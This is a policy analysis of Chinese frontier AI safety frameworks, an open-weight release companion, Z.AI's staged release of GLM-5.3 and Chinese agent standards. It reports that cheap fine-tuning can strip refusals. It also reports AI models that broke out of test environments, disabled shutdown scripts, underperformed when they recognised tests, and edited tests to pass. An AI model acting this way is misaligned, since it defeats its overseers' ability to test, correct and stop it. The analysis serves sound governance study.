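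The same figures suggest that the limit might have to be much lower for an open release. For the release to cause only 0.02 attacks a year, the retrained Larch could complete no more than 0.025% of its attacks. No developer could check that with the network test, because 40 failures in 40 attempts would rule out only rates above about 7% (with 95% confidence). Ruling out rates above 0.025% would take about 12,000 failures in a row. A developer might reasonably accept more risk in exchange for the benefits of openness, but even a limit fifty times higher would be hard to test.

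The yellow zone is the least clear of the three. Offering a model only through the developer's servers keeps it closed, at least for a while. A staged release ends with public weights, as Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 did after security partners had tested it, and the model is then as open as any other. The delay reduces the risk only if people use the time, for instance to fix the software flaws the model can find. The natural rule would require a model to meet the green standard before its weights are released. Tse and colleagues don't state such a rule, so a developer could treat the delay itself as the safeguard.

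### Do safeguards survive further training?

The evidence on most current safeguards is discouraging. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. In one of these papers, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the protections of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, so the weakness isn't unique to open weights. But OpenAI can screen what customers use for training or withdraw the service, and the developer of a downloaded model can do neither.

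Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts an open model for customer service might make it less safe without noticing.

*Unlearning*, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has done little better. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers broke leading methods by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. They add that common tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. The problem also seems to grow with scale, because the gap between what a model can do with and without its safeguards is wider in larger models.

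Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 fit this pattern. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals, and that it could still do most of its normal tasks afterwards. Z.AI released the model in careful stages, but this couldn't prevent people from weakening its refusals.

Filtering the training data looks much more promising, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), cited by Tse and colleagues, removed material relevant to biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Some other methods fail after ten examples, but these models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. They also did no worse on unrelated tasks.

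Filtering training data has limits, though. The models were small compared with frontier models, and a well-resourced actor could retrain one for longer. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which ability.

That last gap may matter most for hacking. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot AI removed dangerous cyber material from a model's training data, but the model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark. A single benchmark can't show how well the filtering worked, and the model might have scored higher without it. Still, the result isn't surprising, because finding flaws in software draws on the general programming skill that customers are paying for. Making a pathogen depends partly on specialised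 facts that a developer can leave out of the training data, so filtering is probably a better defence against biological misuse than against cyberattacks.

For these reasons, Tse and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, some of them outside the developer's control. They want platforms that host models to take over identity checks and monitoring. This could catch some careless users, but the researchers acknowledge that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

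### What the companion leaves out

Tse and colleagues discuss misuse and accidents but deliberately leave out loss of control and systemic risks. They see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights worsens either risk, and say they will add them if such evidence appears. Leaving out systemic risks is defensible. Open weights can spread one model's flaws through thousands of products, a problem the companion covers under accidents, but they also make society less dependent on a few companies.

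Leaving out loss of control is harder to accept, though there are two arguments for it. A model's tendency to deceive or resist its operators comes from training, so it exists whether or not the weights are public. Outside researchers may also find the problem sooner if they can examine the model.

But loss of control also depends on whether people can stop the system, and openness makes that harder. A closed model that tried to copy itself would first have to steal its own weights, while an open one could download them. If a closed model began to escape its operators, the developer could switch it off everywhere, but nobody can recall every copy of an open one. Ding and Anderson report that one open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has already broken out of a test environment at AISI, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. This isn't evidence that openness caused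 the behaviour.

Tse and colleagues are also inconsistent on this point. They adopt all the red lines of Framework 2.0, including those for loss of control, so a developer must suspend the release of a model that crosses one. They recommend lowering the threshold for misuse when a model is open, but don't say whether to do the same for loss of control. Lowering it too would have been the cautious choice, because there is little evidence either way and a release is permanent.

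The lack of numbers is the most serious practical weakness. "Lower" could mean a tenth lower or, as with Larch, hundreds of times lower, and a developer eager to publish will choose the smaller change. Nobody knows the right figures yet, but Tse and colleagues could still have asked each developer to set its own before training, including how much effort its testers will spend retraining the model and at what score it will stop the release. Outsiders could then at least see whether the developer kept to its plan.

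The companion's claim to be the "first comprehensive, evidence-based foundation" for this problem is also debatable. In February, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) had proposed tiers of open release based on demonstrated safety, and in August, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) addressed who might misuse open weights. The companion does cover more of the process than release tiers would, from training data to the duties of hosting platforms. It seems to have attracted little public comment or criticism in English so far.

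The companion contains recommendations but no promises. Z.AI's staff helped write it, and it presents the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example to follow. But Z.AI does not commit in it to testing its next model this way, or to withholding the weights if the results are bad.

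## Have Chinese companies adopted the Framework?

Z.AI has the clearest link to the Framework of any Chinese company, but public evidence shows only that its staff have cited the Framework and built on it, including by co-writing its open-weight companion. In August 2026, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks on safety grounds, though the Framework probably didn't cause the delay. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance have also taken safety steps, but none visibly connected to the Framework. The Laboratory didn't choose any of its own Intern models for its main tests.

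### Four degrees of adoption

"Adoption" could mean anything from a footnote to a cancelled launch, so it helps to separate four degrees:

- *Citing it.* Company staff refer to the Framework in a document, or help to write one that builds on it.
- *Running its tests.* The company tests its own models for the dangers the Framework lists and compares the results with yellow lines.
- *Publishing a policy built on it.* The company states in its own name which findings will make it add safeguards or stop.
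- *Letting it decide a release.* The company releases, restricts or withholds a model because of the zone it falls into.

The last degree is the hardest to prove, because a company that delays a model might have delayed it anyway. Good evidence would be a threshold the company wrote down before testing, followed by a decision that matched the result. A company doesn't reach any of these degrees just because the Laboratory has tested its models, since anyone can, for example, download DeepSeek-R1 and test it without DeepSeek's help.

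| Developer | Highest degree shown | Other relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Citing it | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risk |
| DeepSeek | None | Published safety evaluations of R1; works on reward hacking |
| Moonshot | None | Limits on cyber offence in its Kimi models |
| ByteDance | None | New safety department |
| Alibaba | Open question | The Laboratory tested its Qwen models in both rounds |
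| Tencent | Open question | The Laboratory tested Hunyuan-A13B in 2026 |
| MiniMax | Open question | The Laboratory tested MiniMax-M2.1 in 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Running its tests, but on other developers' models | No Intern model among the main models in either round |

"None" means that the company's known safety steps have no visible link to the Framework. "Open question" does not mean that the company has done nothing. For the third degree, METR's December 2025 list of frontier safety policies is one check that covers all eight developers. None of the twelve companies on the list was Chinese. METR could have missed a document in Chinese, and a company could have published a policy since then.

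### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | Z.AI gives paying subscribers GLM-5.2, before publishing its weights |
| July | The Laboratory and Concordia AI publish Framework 2.0 |
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 and says the weights will follow in two weeks |
| 18 August | Customers can use the model through Z.AI's servers; the weights are still private |
| About 28 August | The weights are due, and Z.AI publishes them after roughly the promised delay |
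| November | Concordia AI and Z.AI publish the open-weight companion |

Z.AI attributed the delay to the model's skill at hacking. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model has to turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours per task, while GLM-5.2 had solved 29. These are Z.AI's own figures, and CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* noted that nobody had independently verified the results Z.AI announced.

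Z.AI calls these abilities "emergent", which makes them sound more accidental than they were. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company may well have underestimated how fast the model would improve, but it must have expected some improvement.

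At first, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings. Z.AI said it would use the two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. According to CNA, the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

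Of these protections, only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy of the model. According to Axios, Z.AI acknowledged in its launch statement that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found the released model's safeguards easy to bypass.

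*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The two-week delay could still have helped if defenders used it to fix the flaws the model had helped to find, but that is very little time. Researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details.

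According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from the Italian technology company noze, Z.AI's public register of flaws had 2,436 findings on 18 August, of which 1,097 were critical or high in severity. Z.AI and its partners had disclosed 53, about 2%, and kept the rest under embargo. Developers may already have repaired some of the embargoed flaws, but with ten days left before the weights were due, it's unlikely that most of the affected software was safe.

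The partners may also have had only a few days' head start over ordinary customers, unless they started before the announcement. On 18 August, four days after the announcement, noze was already describing GLM-5.3 as available through Z.AI's servers.

### Did the Framework guide the release?

There is a reasonable case that it did. Framework 2.0 appeared a month before the announcement, and its three safeguards for yellow-zone models closely match Z.AI's measures. Z.AI's trusted access programme is an identity check, its screening of requests restricts input, and its monitoring is a form of deployment oversight. Z.AI may also have known about Concordia AI's work on open weights before the companion came out. Tse and colleagues thank participants in two workshops on the subject, one in Paris and one at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

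The resemblance is limited evidence that Z.AI adopted the Framework, because Anthropic was a more obvious example to follow. Anthropic was already restricting Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, and Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a challenger to Mythos 5. A company following Anthropic's example would have arrived at much the same safeguards without using the Framework.

Z.AI had sold access to a model before publishing its weights even before GLM-5.3. Dataconomy reports that subscribers to its paid coding plan had GLM-5.2 from 13 June, before the full release of the weights. Such a gap lets the company charge for a model while nobody else can host it, so the delay to GLM-5.3 probably cost Z.AI little and may even have earned it money. The safety reason Z.AI gave in August was new. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia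 AI called this the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds.

Wagner added that the delay showed Chinese management of open-weight risks was becoming more sophisticated, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). He didn't credit the Framework in either remark, although his employer co-wrote it and would have benefited from the publicity. Journalists choose which remarks to print, so the omission is only weak evidence.

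The timetable is stronger evidence against the Framework's influence. Under the Framework, a developer evaluates the model and then decides how to release it. Z.AI announced on the first day, "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". It also said the release would follow its security assessments, so it may have been willing to postpone the date if they went badly. But it named the date before finishing the assessments, so it evidently expected to pass them.

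No published threshold explains why GLM-5.3 needed a delay when earlier models did not. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known software flaws, Z.AI's scores rose from 23.5% for GLM-4.7 to 43.2% for GLM-5, 68.7% for GLM-5.1, 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and 84.5% for GLM-5.3. The test conditions may have differed, but the biggest jumps came with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. On ExploitGym, the big jump came with GLM-5.3. A yellow line based on CyberGym would probably have given a warning several models earlier than one based on ExploitGym. A developer following the Framework would have chosen its indicator in advance.

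The model card contains pages of performance scores and notes on how Z.AI obtained them, but no safety test results, no risk zone and no mention of the Framework. It also doesn't report any attempt to retrain the model for harmful purposes and measure the result, a step that Tse and colleagues call necessary before an open release. Z.AI may have taken that step privately. If it did, publishing a summary would have been the easiest way to show that it had based its release decision on safety evidence.

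Three months later, the companion used GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. They cite Z.AI's statement of 14 August, which was made two weeks before the weights were due and so can show only what the company planned. Z.AI's three contributors to the companion, Wenbin Qiao, Xiaochen Wang and Chen Zhang, may know that the evaluations were complete, but readers can't confirm this from the cited statement. Tse and colleagues also don't say which zone the model was in.

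Most likely, Z.AI staged the release for its own reasons, including real concern about hacking, and the companion later used it as a convenient illustration. The Framework may have influenced the choice of safeguards through Z.AI's contact with Concordia AI. On present evidence, though, Z.AI has reached only the first degree of adoption.

Z.AI's handling of a smaller model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash, raises a further doubt. The company had put it on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha without saying who made it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI later confirmed the model's identity and published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A lighter process was sensible if Flash is much worse at hacking, which it may be. But a developer following the Framework would need to test that before letting anonymous users try the model. If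 Z.AI ran such a test, it should publish the result.

### Safety steps at other companies

DeepSeek published safety evaluations of R1 in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the model. It compared R1 with other leading models and rated its built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with GPT-4o's, and higher when combined with an external system for filtering risky conversations. DeepSeek also warned that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model's harmful answers more practical to carry out, a warning that Tse and colleagues repeat.

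These evaluations are useful, but they don't show that DeepSeek adopted the Framework. *Nature* received the paper in February 2025 and accepted it in mid-July, before Framework 1.0 came out. DeepSeek had released R1's weights in January, and the results were published eight months later, too late to help anyone outside the company judge the release. The higher rating also applies only to the model with the filter, while anyone who downloads the weights gets the version rated moderate.

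In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking in agents, a new safety department at ByteDance, and curbs on cyber offence in Kimi, Moonshot's family of models. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by editing a test so that broken code passes. The newsletter's headlines don't link any of these steps to the Framework, but headlines that short would be unlikely to mention it.

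Each step corresponds to a part of the Framework. A safety department could carry out risk governance, limits on cyber offence are a mitigation, and work on reward hacking is relevant to loss of control. But companies everywhere do these things, and a developer that had never heard of the Framework would have good reasons to do them too. For example, it would want to stop an agent from cheating on tests because such an agent is a bad product and possibly dangerous.

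ByteDance's department would be the most informative of the three if its powers were public. If it can stop a launch, it could apply the Framework's red zone, but if it only advises product teams, it is much closer to an ordinary compliance office. Because Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, it would be useful to know whether the company's limits are in the weights or only in its hosted service.

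### The Laboratory's own models

The Laboratory is in the best position to use the Framework fully because it co-wrote the document, designed the tests and builds its own models. Yet the main list of models in each round of testing includes none of its Intern models, and the Laboratory tested its SafeWork-R1 model for harmful answers but not for self-replication or autonomous hacking.

Lack of expertise at the Laboratory can't be the reason. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account by attendees of the World AI Conference, describes the Laboratory as perhaps China's most technically capable institution for evaluating frontier models. Its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks. At the conference, Zhou presented a process that combines tests of capability, safety, agent behaviour and tool use throughout a model's life.

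The first round of testing included models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to see how risk changes with size, so the Intern models should not be left out just because they may be weak. Testing an Intern model and publishing its zone before release would take the Laboratory little effort. It would also be the first public example of a developer applying the Framework to its own model, and would give other companies more reason to follow the same procedure.

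### Earlier promises

Zhipu, as Z.AI was then called, made a stronger promise before the Framework existed. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments along with companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain how they would keep their models below them. They would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

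METR's list suggests that Zhipu still hadn't published such a policy ten months after the deadline. The companion doesn't fulfil the promise, because it doesn't bind Z.AI. The Framework would make the promise easier to keep, because it already has red lines, yellow lines and zones. Z.AI could publish a short policy that adopts them, adds its own test scores and names the people who decide. That would move Z.AI from the first degree of adoption to the third.

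Many more Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, a domestic pledge from December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance of China and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, run the scheme. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed at first. Concordia AI reports that Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had also joined by July 2025.

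The signatories promised to have safety teams, test their models, protect their data, secure their infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. A sixth commitment was originally to research frontier safety. The July 2025 version broadened it to preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but dropped the references to agents and robots. A seventh commitment covers international dialogue. CAICT released the July version at a session organised by the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

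According to Concordia AI, the updated commitments don't define the frontier risks they refer to. A company could keep all of them and still release a model in the Framework's red zone, as long as it had a safety team and had run some tests. The scheme's website summarises 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them relatively generic, with little detail about any one company. The commitments therefore show that Chinese developers are willing to sign a safety pledge, but not that any of them will accept a rule about when to stop.

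### Independent gradings

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

| Company | Summer 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− |

Z.AI's and DeepSeek's grades both improved in the months after Framework 1.0 appeared, but the grades can't establish that the Framework contributed. Each grade combines many indicators, the panel can change its standards between editions, and DeepSeek's *Nature* paper came out in the same period. A D is also a low grade. xAI and Meta, which had published frontier safety policies, got the same grade in December, so a company's overall grade is weak evidence of whether it has such a policy. Both editions came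 out well before GLM-5.3 was released.

The Institute judges companies mainly on what they make public, which may put Chinese developers at a disadvantage if they report to regulators instead. That objection is weaker when the question is adoption, because outsiders can't check whether a company has followed a policy they can't read.

### Have institutions abroad adopted it?

Zhou Bowen's page at Tsinghua University says that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the Laboratory's work and that later research has cited it. This refers to the first risk analysis report, not the Framework, and the page doesn't name the institutions.

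The risk analysis report has been cited, for instance in the companion, but Concordia AI's staff contributed to both documents, so this isn't independent recognition. It is less clear what adopting the report would mean, because it consists mainly of test results. An institution could adopt its test methods or its yellow lines, and would then probably say so in its own publications. Britain's AISI, for example, could run the Laboratory's self-replication test on a new model and report the score. Until someone names an institution and a document, the claim of adoption is unconfirmed and shouldn't count as evidence that anyone uses the Framework.

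### Why has uptake been so limited?

No law requires companies to follow the Framework, and this seems to matter a great deal in China. Graylin and colleagues report that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and find the existing rules burdensome. Regulators have concentrated more on information security and the content of AI answers than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A company that treats safety this way has little reason to adopt a voluntary procedure for risks that regulators seldom ask about. These observations come from conversations at one conference, but they are consistent with the companies' record.

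The absence of a law can't be the whole explanation, however, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their first policies before the Seoul summit, though no law required them to. Zhipu made a public promise at the summit but still seems not to have published a policy.

Open-weight business models explain part of the pattern. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers publish weights mainly for commercial reasons. Chinese customers pay little for text models, and a growing share of revenue comes from abroad. A company that depends on openness to win foreign users would see a red zone as a threat to its business. Until the companion appeared, it could also fairly say that the Framework's main safeguards didn't suit its products. But Meta published a policy in February 2025 while it was still releasing open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8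 are closed, so the existing safeguards would work for them.

Several developers blamed cost, telling Graylin and colleagues that American chip restrictions leave them with less computing power for safety tests. The shortage is real, but these companies have an interest in saying this because they want the restrictions lifted. Z.AI's record also makes the argument hard to accept for cyber offence. To produce the scores on its model card, it ran GLM-5.3 on 1,507 CyberGym tasks with no time limit and on 869 ExploitGym tasks with limits of up to six hours each, while the Laboratory's first hacking test had only 40 tasks. A company that can run the larger tests for a launch announcement can also compare the results with a yellow line, and writing a policy takes almost no computing power. Cost is a better excuse for skipping experiments such as the Laboratory's persuasion study, which needed nearly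 9,000 people.

Competing standards probably discourage adoption too, although the evidence is less direct. By the time Framework 1.0 came out, 17 companies had signed the domestic commitments, which are easier to meet and have the support of a government institute. Companies also have government standards to deal with, so a manager who has to satisfy both CAICT and the regulators may see the Framework as a third set of paperwork on the same subject.

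The Laboratory's mix of roles may be another obstacle to adoption. Graylin and colleagues point out that it develops frontier models, receives government support, does commercial work and could also evaluate its competitors. They found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand access to models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Z.AI before release, so those companies would have to volunteer their unreleased models to a competitor. The companies could run the tests themselves instead, but they would still be measuring their products against thresholds a competitor had set. Concordia AI develops no frontier models, which may be why Z.AI was willing to write the companion with it.

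## Do Chinese standards require what the Framework recommends?

No binding Chinese standard yet seems to require a company to test a model for severe risks before release and hold it back if the results are bad. The government's main guidance on AI safety describes many of the same dangers as the Framework but, like the Framework, is voluntary. A mandatory standard for AI agents is in preparation and could include such a requirement.

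### Who issues the government's guidance?

The guidance is called the AI Safety Governance Framework, and its name and version numbers are easy to confuse with those of the Laboratory's document. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. TC260 has released a new version every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. Its version 2.0 came out in September 2025, ten months before the Laboratory and Concordia AI published Framework 2.0.

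None of the versions is law. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as non-binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that version 3.0 isn't mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

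TC260's guidance can also become firmer rules quite quickly. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. Chinese companies therefore have a practical reason to read TC260's guidance that they don't have for reading the Framework, even though both are voluntary.

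### How the two documents compare

| | Framework 2.0 (July 2026) | TC260, version 2.0 (September 2025) | TC260, version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A domain with its own red and yellow lines | A future scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, copies itself and seeks power | Also a fault of present models, such as deceiving testers |
| Grading of risks | Three zones, based on environment, threat source and capability | Grades based on intelligence, application and scale | Five levels, based on similar factors |
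| Stop conditions | In the red zone, suspend or restrict development, release or both | "Circuit breakers" for extreme situations | A "bottom line", with prompt measures against serious dangers |
| Open-source release | Left to the open-weight companion | Better assessment of flaws that spread from open models | Stronger management of the open-source ecosystem |

The two documents come closest on loss of control. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework warned in 2024 that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats the danger as a current one too, citing industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a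 test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The last example probably refers to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The Laboratory tests for similar behaviour by asking models to underperform or threatening to shut an agent down. TC260 describes the danger that a model may hide its abilities, but does not explain how to check for this or what test score should lead a developer to act, such as by delaying a launch.

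The documents differ more on grading than the table suggests. TC260's "level of intelligence" roughly corresponds to the Framework's "enabling capability", and its "application" roughly corresponds to the Framework's "deployment environment". TC260 also considers scale, or how widely people use a system, which is a sensible addition. None of its three factors corresponds to the Framework's "threat source".

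The larger difference is in what each document grades. TC260's grade depends on the application, so Larch, the invented hacking-capable model, could get a low grade at a games studio and a high one at a power company. This suits regulators of hospitals or power grids, because TC260 wants them to adapt the grades to their own industries. It is less useful to Larch's developer, who has to decide whether to release the model before knowing who will use it, and whose most dangerous customers won't tell anyone what they are using it for.

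OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, reports that version 3.0 has five risk levels and that individual industries are supposed to add detailed rules for each. The value of a scale depends on what a company must do at each level, so using five levels rather than three zones would achieve little if the added levels didn't require different safeguards.

TC260's approach has stronger outside checks, at least on paper, than the Framework, which relies mainly on a developer's own committees. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0, described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But in the same report, an official at a CAC technical centre conceded that some of the necessary testing doesn't exist yet. He wanted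 regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' guardrails.

As for stopping, TC260 tells regulators and companies to hold a "bottom line" and act promptly on risks to the public, national security or human survival. This is broader and much vaguer than the Framework's red lines. TC260 also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks, so it evidently doesn't consider the question settled. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 are more concrete, but they interrupt a system that is already running. They can't retract an answer that has already helped someone make a poison, or shut down a copy of a model on someone else's computer.

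That last limit matters most for open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including that criminals could use them to train malicious models. They found the proposed countermeasure, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. Elsewhere in version 2.0, TC260 gives more useful advice, which is that developers should exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. Such data filtering looks like the most promising safeguard for open weights, and TC260 recommended it more than a year before the open-weight companion appeared.

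In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that others can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them and users can't adjust their rules. Wen's summary includes stronger management of the open-source ecosystem, but this is much less specific than the companion's advice on testing before release.

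The two documents also differ in scope. TC260's document covers illegal content, biased algorithms and robots that injure people, and it lists foreign export controls that cut off chips or software as a safety risk. A company could work hard on the risks TC260 lists and devote very little of that effort to the severe risks in the Framework.

### The rules for agents

Version 3.0 has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. According to a commentary in OhmyNews, it calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and for a person to approve high-risk operations. When operators retire an agent, they should revoke its credentials and stop any processes it left running.

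These measures would help where the Framework is weak, because limited permissions also restrain an agent that does something nobody asked for. In the Laboratory's self-replication tests, for example, an agent without permission to start new instances would have had to break a technical barrier to copy itself. The final clean-up could remove copies that an operator had missed. But the measures only cover how to run an agent safely. They don't help a developer decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and a criminal running a downloaded model would ignore them.

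The government had already set out a policy on agents on 8 May 2026. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that the CAC issued it jointly with the economic planning and industry regulators. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to the same article, the policy calls for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and to protect agents against poisoned data and manipulation. It also calls for users to know what an agent decides by itself and to keep the final say.

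These points have less force than rules, though news reports call them that. A legal analysis published by Mondaq, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), describes the text as a policy document. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. An unofficial blog translation, *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), is milder, saying the government will "support the development of" mandatory standards in such fields and encourage companies to follow the relevant standards. If the translation is accurate, the policy itself sets no binding standards.

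Existing law can still punish a company after something goes wrong. The Mondaq analysis gives the example of an AI customer service agent that should only look up orders but has permission to issue refunds. If it issues them wrongly, the company could be liable for failing to set proper limits. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but mostly ordinary commercial harm. It is a poor substitute for testing when the possible harm is a biological attack, since no company could pay for the damage.

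None of these accounts of the May policy mentions a test for severe risks before release. The sector tiers wouldn't reliably cover those risks, because a general coding model can have dangerous hacking skills without being a product for a sector such as healthcare. Rules from 2023 do require a company to carry out a security assessment before launching a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion. But the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control of politically sensitive content, as Sheehan and Singer point out, so passing such an assessment is weak evidence about a model's ability to help with a weapon.

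### The mandatory standard

The mandatory standard for agent safety is the measure most likely to create binding duties. Under China's Standardization Law, a company may not sell a product or provide a service that fails a mandatory national standard. By contrast, the agent identity standard that China has already issued is technical guidance, as its GB/Z prefix indicates.

MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported on 30 July that the project for the mandatory standard had recently received approval. At about the same time, standard setters published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. These requirements are separate from the mandatory standard, so they give only a hint of what it might contain. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told reporters that the mandatory standard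 would be the first of its kind in the world.

Earlier work on agent standards suggests that future standards will concentrate on everyday operation. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, summarised a report that proposed eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. The report dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also included limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which are relevant to loss of control. One of the priority standards would cover security testing and evaluation, and tests like the Laboratory's seem to fit best there.

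It is unknown whether the mandatory standard will require such tests before release. Regulators have a reason to want them. On 1 September 2026, the senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India. A standard written in response might well require developers to show that they can contain and stop an agent. Requiring tests for biological or chemical knowledge would be a bigger step. Such knowledge is a property of the underlying model and is dangerous even if the model never acts as an agent.

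### Influence or resemblance?

The best-documented link between TC260's guidance and the Laboratory is a commentary by Wang Yingchun, the Laboratory researcher who co-wrote the position paper on the AI-45° principle. China Daily reports that he wrote on the CAC's website, welcoming the aim of keeping technology under human control as a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He was commenting on version 2.0, which TC260 had already released. The commentary shows that the CAC was willing to publish a Laboratory researcher's interpretation, but not that he or his colleagues wrote any of the guidance.

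The acknowledgements would be better evidence. Sheehan and Singer report that those in version 2.0 include leading research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, OhmyNews counts 26 participating organisations, while 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, names only the Academy and the CAC's technical centre. None of these accounts names Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI, but none gives the full list, so it is unclear whether either took part.

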